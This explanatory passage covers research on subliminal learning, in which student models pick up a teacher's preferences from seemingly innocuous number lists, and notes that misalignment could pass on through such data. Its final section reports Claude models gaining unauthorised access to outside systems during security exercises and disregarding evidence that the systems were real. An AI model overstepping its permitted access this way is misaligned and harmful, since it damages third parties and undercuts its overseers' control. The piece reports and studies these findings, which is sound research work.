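For any training input (u, v), the student's output for (2, 1) rises or stays the same, because the new output is 0.05 × (2u + v)² and a square is never negative. One factor of 2u + v comes from the teacher's output, which reflects how much the teacher's change affects (u, v). The other comes from the student's step, which affects (2, 1) to the same degree.

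Now suppose the student starts at (1, 0) and trains on the input (1, 0). Its output is 1 and the teacher's is 0.2, so the step moves the student to (0.6, 0). Its output for (2, 1) falls from 2 to 1.2, away from the trait. When the two models share a start, they differ only in what the teacher has just learned, but when their starts differ, the student's step mostly corrects other differences.

For a network, let d be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. The student's first step is a multiple of JᵀJd, so its overlap with d is a multiple of |Jd|², which again cannot be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a derivation of this kind for a single step.

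The theorem guarantees less than the experiments show. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it covers the student's first step near the shared start, and does not guarantee that later steps will continue in the same direction. It also does not predict the size of the effect. It applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, while most experiments only give the teacher an instruction.

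In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help to explain how a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference by training on numbers the teacher wrote. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training numbers, the student gained almost none of the preference. The vector's strength also helped to predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect on the original model, and students did not acquire the preference.

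### How far the effect depends on the same model

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models with 160 million parameters and many training settings. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal, and the median gain in those cases.

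| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny.

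Nief's group found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights. They concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small adjustment to them. Tang and colleagues later found the effect when training all the weights, so that conclusion is too strong, although the effect clearly depends on the training settings.

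### What an inspection of the data would miss

A list such as 412, 533, 654 is connected with wolves only inside a particular network, where the weights for numbers and animals happen to be linked. The same list can change one model's preferences but not another's, so examining the list alone cannot show what a model will learn from it.

The teacher's lists differ from ordinary ones in how often some numbers occur. Tang's group replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only the frequency of each number. These draws retained 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a different family, OLMo. An inspector who had a sample from an uninstructed copy of the teacher might notice that some numbers were too common. To learn that the excess was connected to elephants, the inspector would have to train the right model on the numbers and question it.

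This matters because developers often train one model on another's output. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that a student could inherit misalignment from data that contain no misaligned text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned from its own writing, which the other model only scored. The scores were enough to pass on a trait, though the researchers detected no transfer when they built the scoring model on a different model.

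Subliminal learning supports the continuity view in one way, since a model with two coefficients is enough to produce it and the proof needs only calculus. But statisticians usually study a dataset to learn about the population it came from. Few had reason to consider what they could learn about the weights of the model that generated it, because few had ever fitted one model to the output of another with the same starting weights.

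### A situation the tests had left out

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as simulated. In September it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its record and added clearer signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause in the training, and nothing in its account links the incidents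 to narrow fine-tuning. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits, so a larger random sample of the same tests would not have contained one either. Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.
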